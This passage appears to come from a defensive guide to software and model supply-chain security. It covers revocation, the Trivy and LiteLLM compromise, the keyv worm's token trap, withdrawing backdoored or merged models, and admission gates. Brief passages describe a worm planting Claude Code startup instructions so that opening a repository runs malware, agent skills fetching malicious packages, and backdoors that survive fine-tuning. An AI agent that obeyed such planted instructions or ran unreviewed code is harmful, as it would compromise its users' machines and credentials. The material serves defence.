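To withdraw a release, the publisher issues a new targets file without it. An attacker who controls a mirror might keep serving the old files, which still list the release. This can hide the withdrawal only until the timestamp expires, because the updater then refuses to continue. The files also carry version numbers, so the updater will reject a targets file older than one it has already seen.

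Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own keys. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes five offline root keys, three of which must sign any change to the top-level keys. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing at least three would be about 0.12%. The chances are independent only if the keys are well separated, so Sigstore gives them to people in different places and organisations. When Sigstore revokes a key, it can record the time of the compromise so that signatures from before then stay valid.

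TUF takes regular work because a person or program must renew the timestamp before it expires, or updates stop for everyone. Sigstore's *How to Sign a Release of OSS* recommends TUF for software that updates itself but describes it as overwhelming for most small projects.

#### Revoking artifacts instead of keys

The same post advises those projects to "revoke artifacts, not keys." An artifact is a finished file, such as a package or container image. Open-source projects have no dependable way to tell every user that a key can no longer be trusted, but many users already scan for vulnerable files. A project can therefore report a tampered file as it would a vulnerable one, and users' scanners can find it.

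Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* shows how an operator can respond when an attacker takes over a trusted signing account:

1. Remove the account from the identities that the admission check accepts.
2. Replace every running image that the attacker may have supplied.
3. Search Sigstore's public log for everything the account signed, and ask its owner which signatures are genuine.

For a single bad image, the post recommends adding its digest to a blocklist. This is necessary even if the registry has deleted the image, because its signature remains valid and an attacker could offer the same file again.

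A blocklist alone would not stop an attacker who still controls the account and can sign a slightly altered file. The slogan is therefore sound advice for the permanent record, but during an attack the company also has to stop trusting the account. Legitimate images signed only by that account will then fail the check too. If the company tries to redeploy everything at once, some services may not start until another trusted person has signed new builds. Sigstore's signing keys are temporary, so once the owner has recovered the account, the company can trust it again without replacing a key.

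#### AWS Signer

Amazon's signing service, AWS Signer, can revoke a single signature or a *signing profile*, the named identity a team signs under. AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* explains that a revoked package fails the signature check in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. A container image with a revoked signature fails validation at deployment. Neither check stops a copy that is already running.

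To revoke a profile, the company chooses a time in the past from which the profile's signatures no longer count. It can then move that time earlier but not later, and it cannot undo the revocation. If the chosen time is too early, the company will have to sign its legitimate files again under another profile. Revocation checks end six months after a signature expires. From then on, the expiry check has to reject the file, so the company should never switch that check off.

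#### Yanking, quarantine and deletion

On PyPI, a maintainer can *yank* a release, which makes the standard installer skip it unless the user asks for that exact version. This protects people who install the newest version, but a company that locked a malicious release before it was yanked will keep installing it. Yanking therefore suits a release with an ordinary bug better than one with malware.

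Quarantine stops downloads while PyPI's staff investigate. It can cover a whole project, including its clean versions, which is another reason for the company to store its own replacement. Quarantine can also start automatically when enough trusted reporters flag a project, as happened with Telnyx in March, but the first report in that case came 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload.

Deleting a component permanently removes its files from the registry, but copies remain in mirrors, in container images and on laptops. Deletion can also make an investigation harder if nobody has saved the malicious file. An operator should keep one copy offline, where nothing can run it.

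### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with credentials that another project, Trivy, had not fully revoked. Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that can also generate component inventories. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated build setup and stole a powerful access token.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March. According to the company's explanation in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), it replaced its credentials over a few days, and a token that still worked could have let the attacker read the new secrets. Suppose token A can read the project's stored secrets and token B can publish releases. If the team replaces B while A still works, the attacker can use A to read the new B, and can still use B after the team revokes A the next day.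 The team has to disable both together, or start with the token that can read the others.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attacker published a malicious Trivy release on 19 March, in a further attack. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, to malicious code. Each false commit copied the author, date and message of the original, so a version from 2022 still appeared to date from 2022. Anyone who rolled back to one of the moved tags would have run the malware. A rollback is safe only if it uses a digest or a full commit identifier recorded before the attack.

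The attacker left one tag, 0.35.0, unmoved. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* credits a GitHub feature that locks releases after publication, and recommends it as the most important step a maintainer can take. Aqua gives the same explanation in its account, but elsewhere says that the tag already pointed to the code the attacker was using as a base, so the attacker had little reason to move it. The tag is therefore weak evidence for locking releases, though doing so is still a good idea.

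Aqua detected the attack after about three hours and began removing the malicious files, but some users of trivy-action remained exposed for another nine hours, until 05:40 UTC the next morning. Deleting the malicious releases had not closed every route into the company's systems, and on 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious container images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

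LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline without pinning the version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. They believe the malicious scanner read those credentials while scanning. On 24 March, attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI.

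LiteLLM probably had a chance to prevent this. On 20 March, Aqua published guidance telling users to replace any secret that an affected pipeline could access. If the malicious scanner had already run at LiteLLM by then, the company had more than three days to disable its publishing credentials. Pinning Trivy to a known commit or running it in its own environment would also have protected those credentials.

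The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, because the image's build pinned its dependencies, but it did affect others. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security.

The Eclipse Foundation concludes that a project should list and revoke every secret available to an affected build. It also recommends writing a plan for this in advance and rehearsing it with more than one person, since the work may have to be done in the middle of the night. A company that only uses such software needs the same plan, because its own secrets may be in the archive too.

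### The keyv worm

Aqua's experience suggests revoking every stolen credential as fast as possible. In August 2026, following that advice at once could have triggered a trap.

The malicious release of keyv, the JavaScript storage library, contained a worm that stole npm credentials and used them to infect other packages the victim could publish. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports more than 400 infected packages. On each infected machine, the worm also left a program that watched one of the stolen tokens.

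In the trap described in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026), the program used the stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the program ran a command that the attacker had supplied and could change remotely, then deleted its own files. Nobody could know in advance whether that command would erase data, reinstall the malware or do nothing. After 24 hours, the program removed itself even if the token still worked.

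Disconnecting the machine from the network made revocation safer. Without a connection, the program received no rejection from GitHub, so the trap did not go off, and the machine could not send out more stolen data. Marinho recommends this order:

1. Disconnect the machine, but leave it switched on, because its memory is evidence.
2. Copy the watcher's files and the malware without running them.
3. Stop the watcher and remove everything that would restart it.
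4. Revoke the credentials, starting with the npm token that spreads the worm.
5. Check what the attacker did with them, such as publishing packages or using cloud accounts.

Machines that definitely ran the malware, and all build servers, need to be rebuilt from scratch, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* reports that the security company Wiz advised users to remove the packages, rebuild affected systems and rotate credentials. That sequence is compatible with Marinho's but does not mention isolation, so a team that split the list among several people could have revoked the tokens while an infected laptop was still online.

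Delaying revocation is also risky, because an attacker can use a stolen token from any computer while the victim's machine is disconnected. The company therefore has to isolate machines within minutes. The hardest case is a machine that the company has not found, because revocation could set off the trap there.

The keyv worm made finding those machines unusually hard. Many victims had never chosen keyv, which often arrived through ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, with two other packages in between. A developer could also be infected without installing anything, because the worm added startup instructions for Claude Code and the editor VS Code to the repositories it reached. Opening one of these repositories in either program could run the malware. A search limited to installation logs would have missed these cases. Elastic Security Labs found that the main malicious file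 had two names but the same digest, so searching for the digest was more reliable than searching for either name.

The trap also complicates proposals for automatic revocation. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard under which every leaked credential would be disabled, or in the process of being disabled, within sixty seconds of its discovery. That would have helped LiteLLM, whose leaked master key worked for months. But a service that disables a key automatically may have no information about whether the machine it came from is still online. Quick revocation is still better for most leaks, but if a machine has run unknown malware, the company's plan should call for isolating it before revoking its keys, and the company's drill should measure how long isolation takes.

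### Cached weights

Deleting a model from the hub may have no effect on the company. Hugging Face's download library keeps a local copy of each file. If the company has pinned a commit and the file is already in this cache, the library can load it without contacting the site. Pinning protects the company from unwanted changes, but for the same reason the company may not notice that a model has been withdrawn.

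The company therefore needs its own blocklist of weight digests, and the program that loads the model should check it every time it starts. The company should also search caches, shared drives, backups and container images for those digests. Deleting the files does not stop a server that has already loaded the weights into memory, so the server has to restart with the replacement.

The company can test the blocklist with a small, harmless model. It loads the model on several machines, adds the model's digest to the blocklist, disconnects one machine from the internet, and then restarts them all. If the disconnected machine still loads the model, the block depends on a connection that may be unavailable during an attack.

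### Adapters merged into a model

While an adapter remains a separate file, the company can withdraw it by unloading it and returning to the base model. Many operators merge the adapter into the base weights instead, because the merged model runs slightly faster. For the most common kind of adapter, known as LoRA, merging changes each affected table of weights W as follows:

W′ = W + sBA

Here B and A are the two small tables in the adapter, and s sets the strength of its effect. Subtracting sBA would restore W in exact arithmetic, but computers round the stored weights, so subtraction may not restore the original bytes. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1, because the next value above 1 is about 1.008. Subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996.

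The rounding error left by subtracting the bad adapter is small, but the result no longer matches the base model's digest, and the company cannot easily tell that error from remains of the adapter. Subtraction works even less well if somebody has since compressed or fine-tuned the merged model. The safe method is to discard the merged model and start again from the original base. Operators should therefore admit a merged model only if they have kept the base weights, each adapter and the merging recipe.

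### Models derived from a withdrawn one

To find the models derived from a bad one, the company starts at that model in the lineage graph and follows every arrow forward.

In the assistant's case, a backdoor in the laboratory's base model would make all the later models suspect. A fault introduced by the hobbyist's merge would not affect the university's fine-tuned version. The company should quarantine every descendant of the faulty model, since a backdoor may survive further training.

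A fallback model from a different publisher may be a fine-tuned version of the same base as the model it would replace, in which case one notice would withdraw both. Before admission, the company should compare the two models' lineages and choose a fallback that shares as few ancestors as possible.

A withdrawn model may also have produced data, such as text that the company has used to train another model, or the assistant's document index. If the company replaces the embedding model, the removal time has to include rebuilding the index. For a large document collection, this could take much longer than the 45 minutes assumed earlier. Keeping a second index ready takes extra storage but makes the switch almost immediate.

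### Hosted models that the provider changes

A company that uses a hosted model has no digest to block and no old copy to restore. It can block the model's name at the gateway that carries its requests, but that does not help it detect when a different model is being served under the same name.

If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the company should use one instead of a general name that always leads to the newest version. The contract can require the provider to give notice before it changes or retires a version. The company can also send the same test questions every day and check whether the results change.

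Such a test needs enough questions to separate a real change from chance. If the model normally answers 95% of 400 independent questions correctly, its daily score will usually fall within about two percentage points of that figure:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.021

A fall to 90% would stand out, but a fall to 94% could easily be chance. A dormant backdoor would probably not affect the score.

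The replacement can be another provider's model or an open model on the company's own servers. The company needs to test either one with the assistant's prompts and filters, because instructions written for one model often work less well with another. It can rehearse the switch by sending a small share of requests to the replacement each week, which also shows whether the replacement has enough capacity. During a real withdrawal, the company should disable the access keys it gave the old provider, including any that let the hosted model read customer records or use other tools.

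## Combining the checks into one decision

The company now has evidence about each component's contents, advisories, signature, origin and any withdrawal. It still needs a rule that turns this evidence into one decision, and it must enforce the rule at a point components cannot bypass.

### The decision rule

Each of the five conditions returns *pass*, *fail* or *unknown*. A fail means the company has found a problem, and an unknown means it lacks evidence it needs.

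| Condition | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The digest matches, and the inventory has no gap that matters for the intended use | The files differ from the recorded digest | The inventory is missing or empty, or has such a gap |
| Advisories | No malware notice or unresolved critical advisory applies, and the release has reached the minimum age | A malware notice applies, attackers already exploit an unresolved flaw, or a reviewer has confirmed that a critical flaw affects this deployment | Nobody has reviewed a critical match yet, the advisory has no usable version range, or the release is too new |
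| Signature | The expected identity signed these exact files, or the policy does not require a signature for this kind of component | The files do not match the signature, or the publisher denies signing them | A required signature is missing or unverifiable, or comes from an unexpected identity |
| Origin | The build record, lineage or an independent rebuild matches what the company expects | The evidence contradicts the publisher's account, for example because the weights do not resemble the stated base model | The record is missing or incomplete, or names an unfamiliar source |
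| Withdrawal | The company has tested every part of the revocation path | A test failed, and the company has no way to fix the problem | Nobody has run the test, or the company is still building a missing part |

The outcome follows from the worst result:

```
if any condition fails:            block
else if any condition is unknown:  quarantine
else:                              allow
```

The five results can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways. One leads to allow, 31 lead to quarantine, and 211 lead to block. These are few enough that the company can run all of them through its software before relying on it. The test should confirm that every combination produces an outcome and that better evidence never produces a worse outcome. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proves the same two properties for a much larger set of rules, used to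 rate how feasible various attacks on an AI project are.

If a scanner crashes or an advisory database does not respond, the condition is unknown. The company's software has to handle this case explicitly, because an empty response can look the same as a clean one.

The company should decide in advance which evidence each kind of component needs. If it waits until a component arrives, whoever wants that component will argue for a lower standard. Because few open-source packages are signed, the company might require signatures only for models, adapters, and packages that handle passwords or customer data.

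Quarantine also needs a deadline. If the missing evidence has not arrived after two weeks, for example, a named person should either block the component or grant an exception.

### Four hypothetical components

Suppose the company is considering four components for the assistant:

- **A serving library** with a critical flaw that affects the deployment. A fixed version is available. The library is unsigned, but an independent rebuild from the expected source produced the same file.
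- **A quantized model** from a volunteer who does not sign files or name the original weights.
- **A new package** that its publisher released 20 minutes ago, with a valid signature and build record.
- **An adapter** with no signature or inventory. When the company removed it in a test, the assistant stopped working, and the company has no replacement.

| Condition | Serving library | Quantized model | New package | Adapter |
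|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unknown |
| Advisories | Fail | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |
| Signature | Unknown | Unknown | Pass | Unknown |
| Origin | Pass | Unknown | Pass | Unknown |
| Withdrawal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Outcome | Block | Quarantine | Quarantine | Block |

The block on the library covers only the flawed version. The fixed version is a separate component and has to go through its own check. If it is unsigned too, someone at the company can review it and sign it.

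The company can resolve the quantized model's unknowns by obtaining the original weights and quantizing them in-house. If it finds a fallback for the adapter, the adapter moves from block to quarantine, because four conditions are still unknown.

The new package only needs a delay before admission. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40.

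### Adding a genuine signature

Now suppose that each component has a genuine signature from the person or project that published it, and that the company expected that signer.

| Component | Signature condition | Outcome | Why the outcome stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving library | Unknown → pass | Block | The signed code still contains the flaw |
| Quantized model | Unknown → pass | Quarantine | The signature identifies the volunteer but not the original weights |
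| New package | Pass, as before | Quarantine | An attacker with the publisher's account or build system could have signed it |
| Adapter | Unknown → pass | Block | The company still cannot do without it |

A signature changes the outcome only when it is the only evidence missing. For example, if a new IBM Granite model meets the other four conditions but arrives without its signature file, the company quarantines it. The company can admit the model once it obtains the file and verifies the signature.

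### Scores and blocking conditions

A valid signature usually lowers the chance that a release is malicious, but if the company adds up the evidence, a signature can offset an exploitable flaw. Suppose the company gives each condition 20 points for a pass, 10 for an unknown and none for a fail, and admits anything with at least 75 points. The unsigned serving library scores 70 and stays out. With a signature, it scores 80 and enters production, although an attacker can still exploit the same flaw.

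Changing the weights lets a different failure through. If the advisory condition is worth 40 points and each of the others 15, the signed library scores 60 and is not admitted. But a component that the company cannot withdraw scores 85 if it passes everything else, and is admitted. With equal weights, the company would have to set the threshold above 90 to stop every component with a single unknown, and then only a perfect score would pass. The company would then admit the same components as under the rule, but it could not use the score to decide whether to block or quarantine the others, because one failure and two unknowns both give 80 points.

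*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) explains why one kind of evidence cannot replace another. A signature does not help if developers can download the component by a route that skips the signature check. An internal mirror does not help if the component's tag can move to different files. A fixed digest does not help the company remove a compromised component if the company has no record of where the component runs.

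Some scores multiply instead of adding. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, propose a readiness score for language-model systems:

score = Φ × (1 − weighted average of the operational risks)

Each security problem multiplies Φ by 1 − αE, where E is the measured size of the problem and α is its severity, so good results elsewhere can no longer fully cancel it. However, if αE is 0.2, an otherwise perfect system scores 0.8, and a threshold of 0.75 would still admit it. The score drops to zero only if αE reaches 1. A company that sets α high enough for every critical flaw to reduce the score to zero has in effect added a blocking condition.

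One measure can still substitute for another within a condition. Huang and colleagues divide security measures into mandatory ones, where the weakest counts, and compensating ones, where the strongest counts. Similarly, a working mitigation can replace a software update under the advisory condition, and a signature from the company's own reviewer can replace the publisher's.

An overall risk score can improve while the worst risk stays the same, as results from Huang and colleagues also show. They recalculated the ratings for five open-source AI projects as if each had strengthened the same group of security measures. For KServe, a program for serving models, the overall risk index fell from 198 to 184. For vLLM, the number of attack techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from zero to nine. The worst risk did not change because the projects still lacked essential protections against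 some attacks.

A score is useful for deciding which quarantined component to review first. The company could prioritize fixes for flaws in software it already runs, then components that many people are waiting for. EPSS can help rank the fixes. The new package doesn't need to be in this queue, because a timer can release it. A poor ranking may delay an urgent fix, but it cannot cause a component with missing evidence to be admitted.

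### The gate proposed by Tan and colleagues

The gate that Tan and colleagues propose for language models has the same three outcomes and relies on two groups of claims from the publisher. *Training claims* describe the data, code, software, settings and hardware behind a model. *Release claims* give the model's digest and file format, declare any embedded code, summarise scans and tests, and list the permissions the model needs. The publisher signs the training claims and ties them to the model's digest, so nobody can reuse them for another file. The release claims go into a CycloneDX inventory.

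The gate applies file-format rules, scans for embedded code, checks the format of these claims, and verifies any signatures and build records. It produces a machine-readable record of every decision. A model without trustworthy provenance can still pass if the other evidence is sufficient, so the gate is somewhat more lenient than a rule that requires provenance for every model.

After admitting a model, the design also gives it only the permissions it needs, limits its access to files and the network, and records its activity in a central log. These restrictions are useful because no admission check can rule out a backdoor in the weights. However, the design does not test whether the company could withdraw the model later.

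Tan and colleagues have not reported results yet. They plan to test the gate on a reconstruction of a known package attack on PyTorch, on malicious files from Hugging Face, and on models with planted backdoors. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would do very well on this measure, so the most informative figures will be the planned counts of harmless components the gate stops and of exceptions people request.

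### Where to enforce the rule

The company can enforce the rule at several points between the download and the running application.

| Place | When the check runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal package mirror | When a component first enters the company | Anything that people or programs download directly |
| Build pipeline | When the company builds its application | Finished images from outside, and anything the application downloads later |
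| Kubernetes admission controller | When a container is about to start | Models and packages that the container downloads after it starts |
| Model load | Just before a program reads the weights | Flaws in the program that loads them |

Kubernetes is widely used software that runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Before it starts a container, it can send the request to an *admission controller*, which may change or reject it.

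The mirror is the best place to run the full check, because the check can stop a component there before any other machine has a copy. The mirror can store each decision under the component's digest, so later checkpoints only have to look up a current decision for that digest. A company without Kubernetes could start with checks at the mirror and at model load.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool for the last point. Before Kubernetes starts an application, the tool adds a small container that verifies the model's signature. If verification fails, the application does not start. When Sigstore introduced the tool, it was an early version that could check only models on storage attached to the container. It also skipped any application created without a particular label, even if someone had forgotten to add it.

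#### A tag that changes after the check

Suppose an admission controller correctly verifies the image behind the tag `assistant:stable` at 10:00. At 10:01, an attacker moves the tag to another image. At 10:02, a machine uses the tag to download and run that second image, which nobody has checked.

The controller can prevent this by replacing the tag in the request with the digest it verified. SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* explains that its verification function returns this digest, but the policy has to make sure the container starts from it. In SUSE's ready-made policy, replacing the tag is optional, so the company should confirm the option is on. The controller in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* resolves tags itself.

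#### A check that passes when its service is down

Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes the default behaviour of Gatekeeper 3.17, a policy tool for Kubernetes. If Gatekeeper is down or unreachable, Kubernetes admits every request. A later audit should find anything that broke the rules, but malicious code may have run by then. Under the three-valued rule, an unreachable service gives an unknown result, so the container should not start.

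Rejecting requests during an outage can prevent the cluster from recovering. If every machine in the cluster fails, Kubernetes needs Gatekeeper's approval to add a new one, but Gatekeeper cannot start without a machine. An administrator can break this loop by deleting the setting that sends requests to Gatekeeper. Deleting it also switches off the check, so the company should restrict who can do this and send an alert whenever someone does.

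The company can make outages rarer by running several copies of the service on machines that do not share a power supply or network switch. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* also suggests that a service that modifies requests may let them through when it fails, provided that a second service checks the final result. For images, the first service would replace tags with digests, and the second would reject any request that still contained a tag.

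A configuration mistake can also leave a check inactive. By default, Sigstore's controller covers only the sections of a cluster that have opted in, so a new section has no protection until someone adds a label. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) describes a project whose settings contained `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. The setting appeared to delay new releases by four days but did not delay them. The company can catch such mistakes by regularly submitting a harmless component that the checks should reject. It should repeat the test with the checking service switched off.

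#### Components that avoid the check

A rule at the mirror has no effect on a file that a developer downloads in a browser or copies from a colleague. Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues (2026) list other routes in *ZitPit*, including alternative registries and Git repositories that fetch further repositories. They are especially concerned about AI coding agents, because an agent asked to set up a project may download the code, install its dependencies and run scripts before anyone reviews them.

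The company can prevent many direct downloads by letting build and production machines reach outside registries only through the mirror. Developers' laptops are harder to restrict, but developers have less reason to bypass a fast mirror. Taylor and colleagues timed the initial Git request for five public repositories. It typically took 433 to 1,062 milliseconds when sent directly and 32 to 44 milliseconds when served from an approved copy on disk. They did not time full downloads or package installations.

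An approved component can also fetch an unapproved one later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills (2026)* describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless Python script names a package without fixing its version. After the script passes review, the attacker publishes a malicious version of that package, and the next run installs it. Reviewing the script again would not help, because it never changes. Fixing the versions of all its dependencies would help, as would running the script without access to outside registries.

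Some tools check a component only when they first select it. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional policy of refusing a release if its publishing evidence is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro found that pnpm 10 does not apply this policy to versions already in a lockfile. A company that introduces a new rule should therefore also apply it to everything it has already admitted.

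### Signed verification summaries

If the mirror runs the full check, the later enforcement points need a reliable way to learn the result. A *verification summary* is a signed statement that a particular verifier checked a component against a particular policy. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a standard format with these main fields:

| Field | Content | How the recipient uses it |
|---|---|---|
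| `subject` | The component's name and digest | Confirms that the summary covers the file in hand |
| `verifier` | Who ran the check | Compares it with a list of trusted verifiers |
| `timeVerified` | When the check ran | Rejects a result that is too old |
| `policy` | The address and, ideally, the digest of the policy | Confirms which version of the rules applied |
| `inputAttestations` | The evidence behind the decision, if the verifier lists it | Allows a second check |
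| `verificationResult` | `PASSED` or `FAILED` | Gives the outcome |
| `dependencyLevels` | How many dependencies reached each SLSA level | Shows whether weak dependencies remain |

The format has no value that means "quarantined", so the mirror can issue a `PASSED` summary only for components it allows, while the later points treat a missing summary as unknown.

The recipient has to check the signer as well as the verifier's name, because anyone can claim a trusted name. SLSA therefore requires recipients to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's deployment service.

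A missing `dependencyLevels` field means that the verifier makes no claim about the component's dependencies, while an empty field means that the component has none. Software that treats the two alike would count unknown dependencies as a pass.

Summaries also let a supplier prove that a check took place without revealing its own suppliers or an unpublished security fix. The buyer then needs to know which policy the verifier applied. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes Macaron, a tool that includes the policy's text in the summary so the buyer can read what the verifier tested.

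A summary from last month does not cover an advisory published yesterday, and the SLSA format doesn't include an expiry date. The company should set a maximum age for summaries and let its blocklist override them. If it tightens its policy, it can use the old policy's digest to find the components it needs to check again.

### Exceptions

Sometimes the company will need a component that fails the check. An exception lets it in but should not change the recorded result. If the advisory condition failed, the record should still show the failure, along with the exception's owner, reason and expiry date. Otherwise, the component will appear unaffected to the next person who searches for that flaw.

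An exception should cover one digest, one condition and one use. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned on pnpm's policy, and 37.1% of them exempted some releases. Most of these named exact versions, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages, which can be dangerous. For example, the policy blocked version 0.30.3 of the axios package, a legitimate release by the maintainers. A company that responded by exempting all of axios would also have admitted 0.30.4, which an attacker published.

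Exceptions often stay in place after the reason for them has gone, because nothing breaks when people forget them. Sigstore's controller, for example, can admit every image from a chosen registry without checking signatures. Somebody might add such a rule during an outage and never remove it. Conforma, a tool that checks software against a policy, offers a better approach. Its *Policy Configuration* describes a field called `effectiveUntil`, which lets the company give an exclusion an end date. After that date, the normal rule applies again automatically.

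The company also needs to decide what happens to running copies when an exception expires. Stopping them immediately could take the assistant offline. A reasonable procedure is to warn the owner a week ahead, refuse new deployments from the expiry date, and switch running copies to the tested replacement. If a malware notice is confirmed, the company should allow no exception for production.

### The cost of strictness for small teams

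A strict rule takes staff time and can delay the fixes the company needs most. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages with pnpm's policy switched on, and 1.6% of the installations failed. The failure rate was 7.6% among 997 recently updated packages.

A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In 2023, a maintainer of the semver package published the fix for an older version line by hand, without the build record that newer versions carried. The policy treated the missing record as a sign of a possible takeover and could not distinguish this release from a real attack that left the same evidence.

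Suppose a team of three developers takes in 200 new versions a week and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one that the rule stops. If the rule stops 1.6% of them, the reviews take about an hour a week. At 7.6% they take about five hours, which may be more than the team can spare. These figures cover only one evidence rule. Adding conditions for inventories, lineage and withdrawal would stop more components.

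If reviews take too long, people will look for a way around them. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues count approval delays and the frequency of emergency overrides as part of a system's security. A small team is therefore better off with a few automatic rules it keeps switched on than with a complete policy it routinely overrides.

Projects that delay new releases seem to prefer simple settings. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that use Dependabot and found 135 that had adopted its delay feature. Nearly all set one general delay, most often seven days, and fewer than 10% used the separate settings for major, minor and patch updates. Of the 75 adoptions motivated only by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated tool. This suggests that good defaults and warnings could help teams without a security specialist, although popular open-source projects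 may behave differently from small companies.

For the assistant, a small team could automate the malware check, the release delay and the digest comparison for all packages. The team could reserve human review for models, adapters and anything with access to passwords or customer data.

### Lighter rules for isolated research

A researcher comparing ten unfamiliar models needs less assurance than a company connecting one of them to customer records. Brandes proposes matching the controls to a component's *execution authority*, meaning the harm it could do where it runs. The scale is 0 for a file that never runs, 1 for an isolated test, 2 for a build system or a developer's computer, and 3 for production.

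Brandes also rates three controls from 0 to 3: how firmly the company has identified the component (I), how well it controls the route by which the component enters (G), and how quickly it can withdraw it (R). The company can admit the component directly if the weakest control is at least as strong as the component's authority (A):

min(I, G, R) ≥ A

Suppose the quantized model has a fixed version (I = 2) and comes through an internal mirror (G = 2), but the company could remove it only by hand, and only from machines it knows about (R = 1). The lowest score is 1, which is enough for an isolated test but not for a build system or production. The company can improve the weakest control or give the model less authority.

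Brandes has applied the scale to six kinds of component but has not yet tested its predictions on a large sample of organisations. The scale also has no separate condition for known flaws, so the company would still need to check advisories. Its main advantage is that it rates a component for a particular use, so the same container image can be acceptable in a disposable test but not as the basis for production software.

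The lighter rule is safe only if the test machine is actually isolated. The machine should hold no customer data or reusable passwords and have no route to production or the open internet. It should not hold known malware unless the research is meant to study it.

ZitPit has several levels between block and allow. A component may be approved only for downloading, for unpacking, for building without a network connection, or for running tests without access to secrets. The company could keep the quantized model at the last of these levels while it looks for the model's original weights.

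Successful experiments tend to move into production, and an unchecked model may reach real users within days of a demonstration. The record of each decision should therefore name the permitted use, and the production loader should reject any model approved only for research. Anything the researchers make from that model, such as a merged version or a training dataset, needs the same restriction until the original passes the full check.
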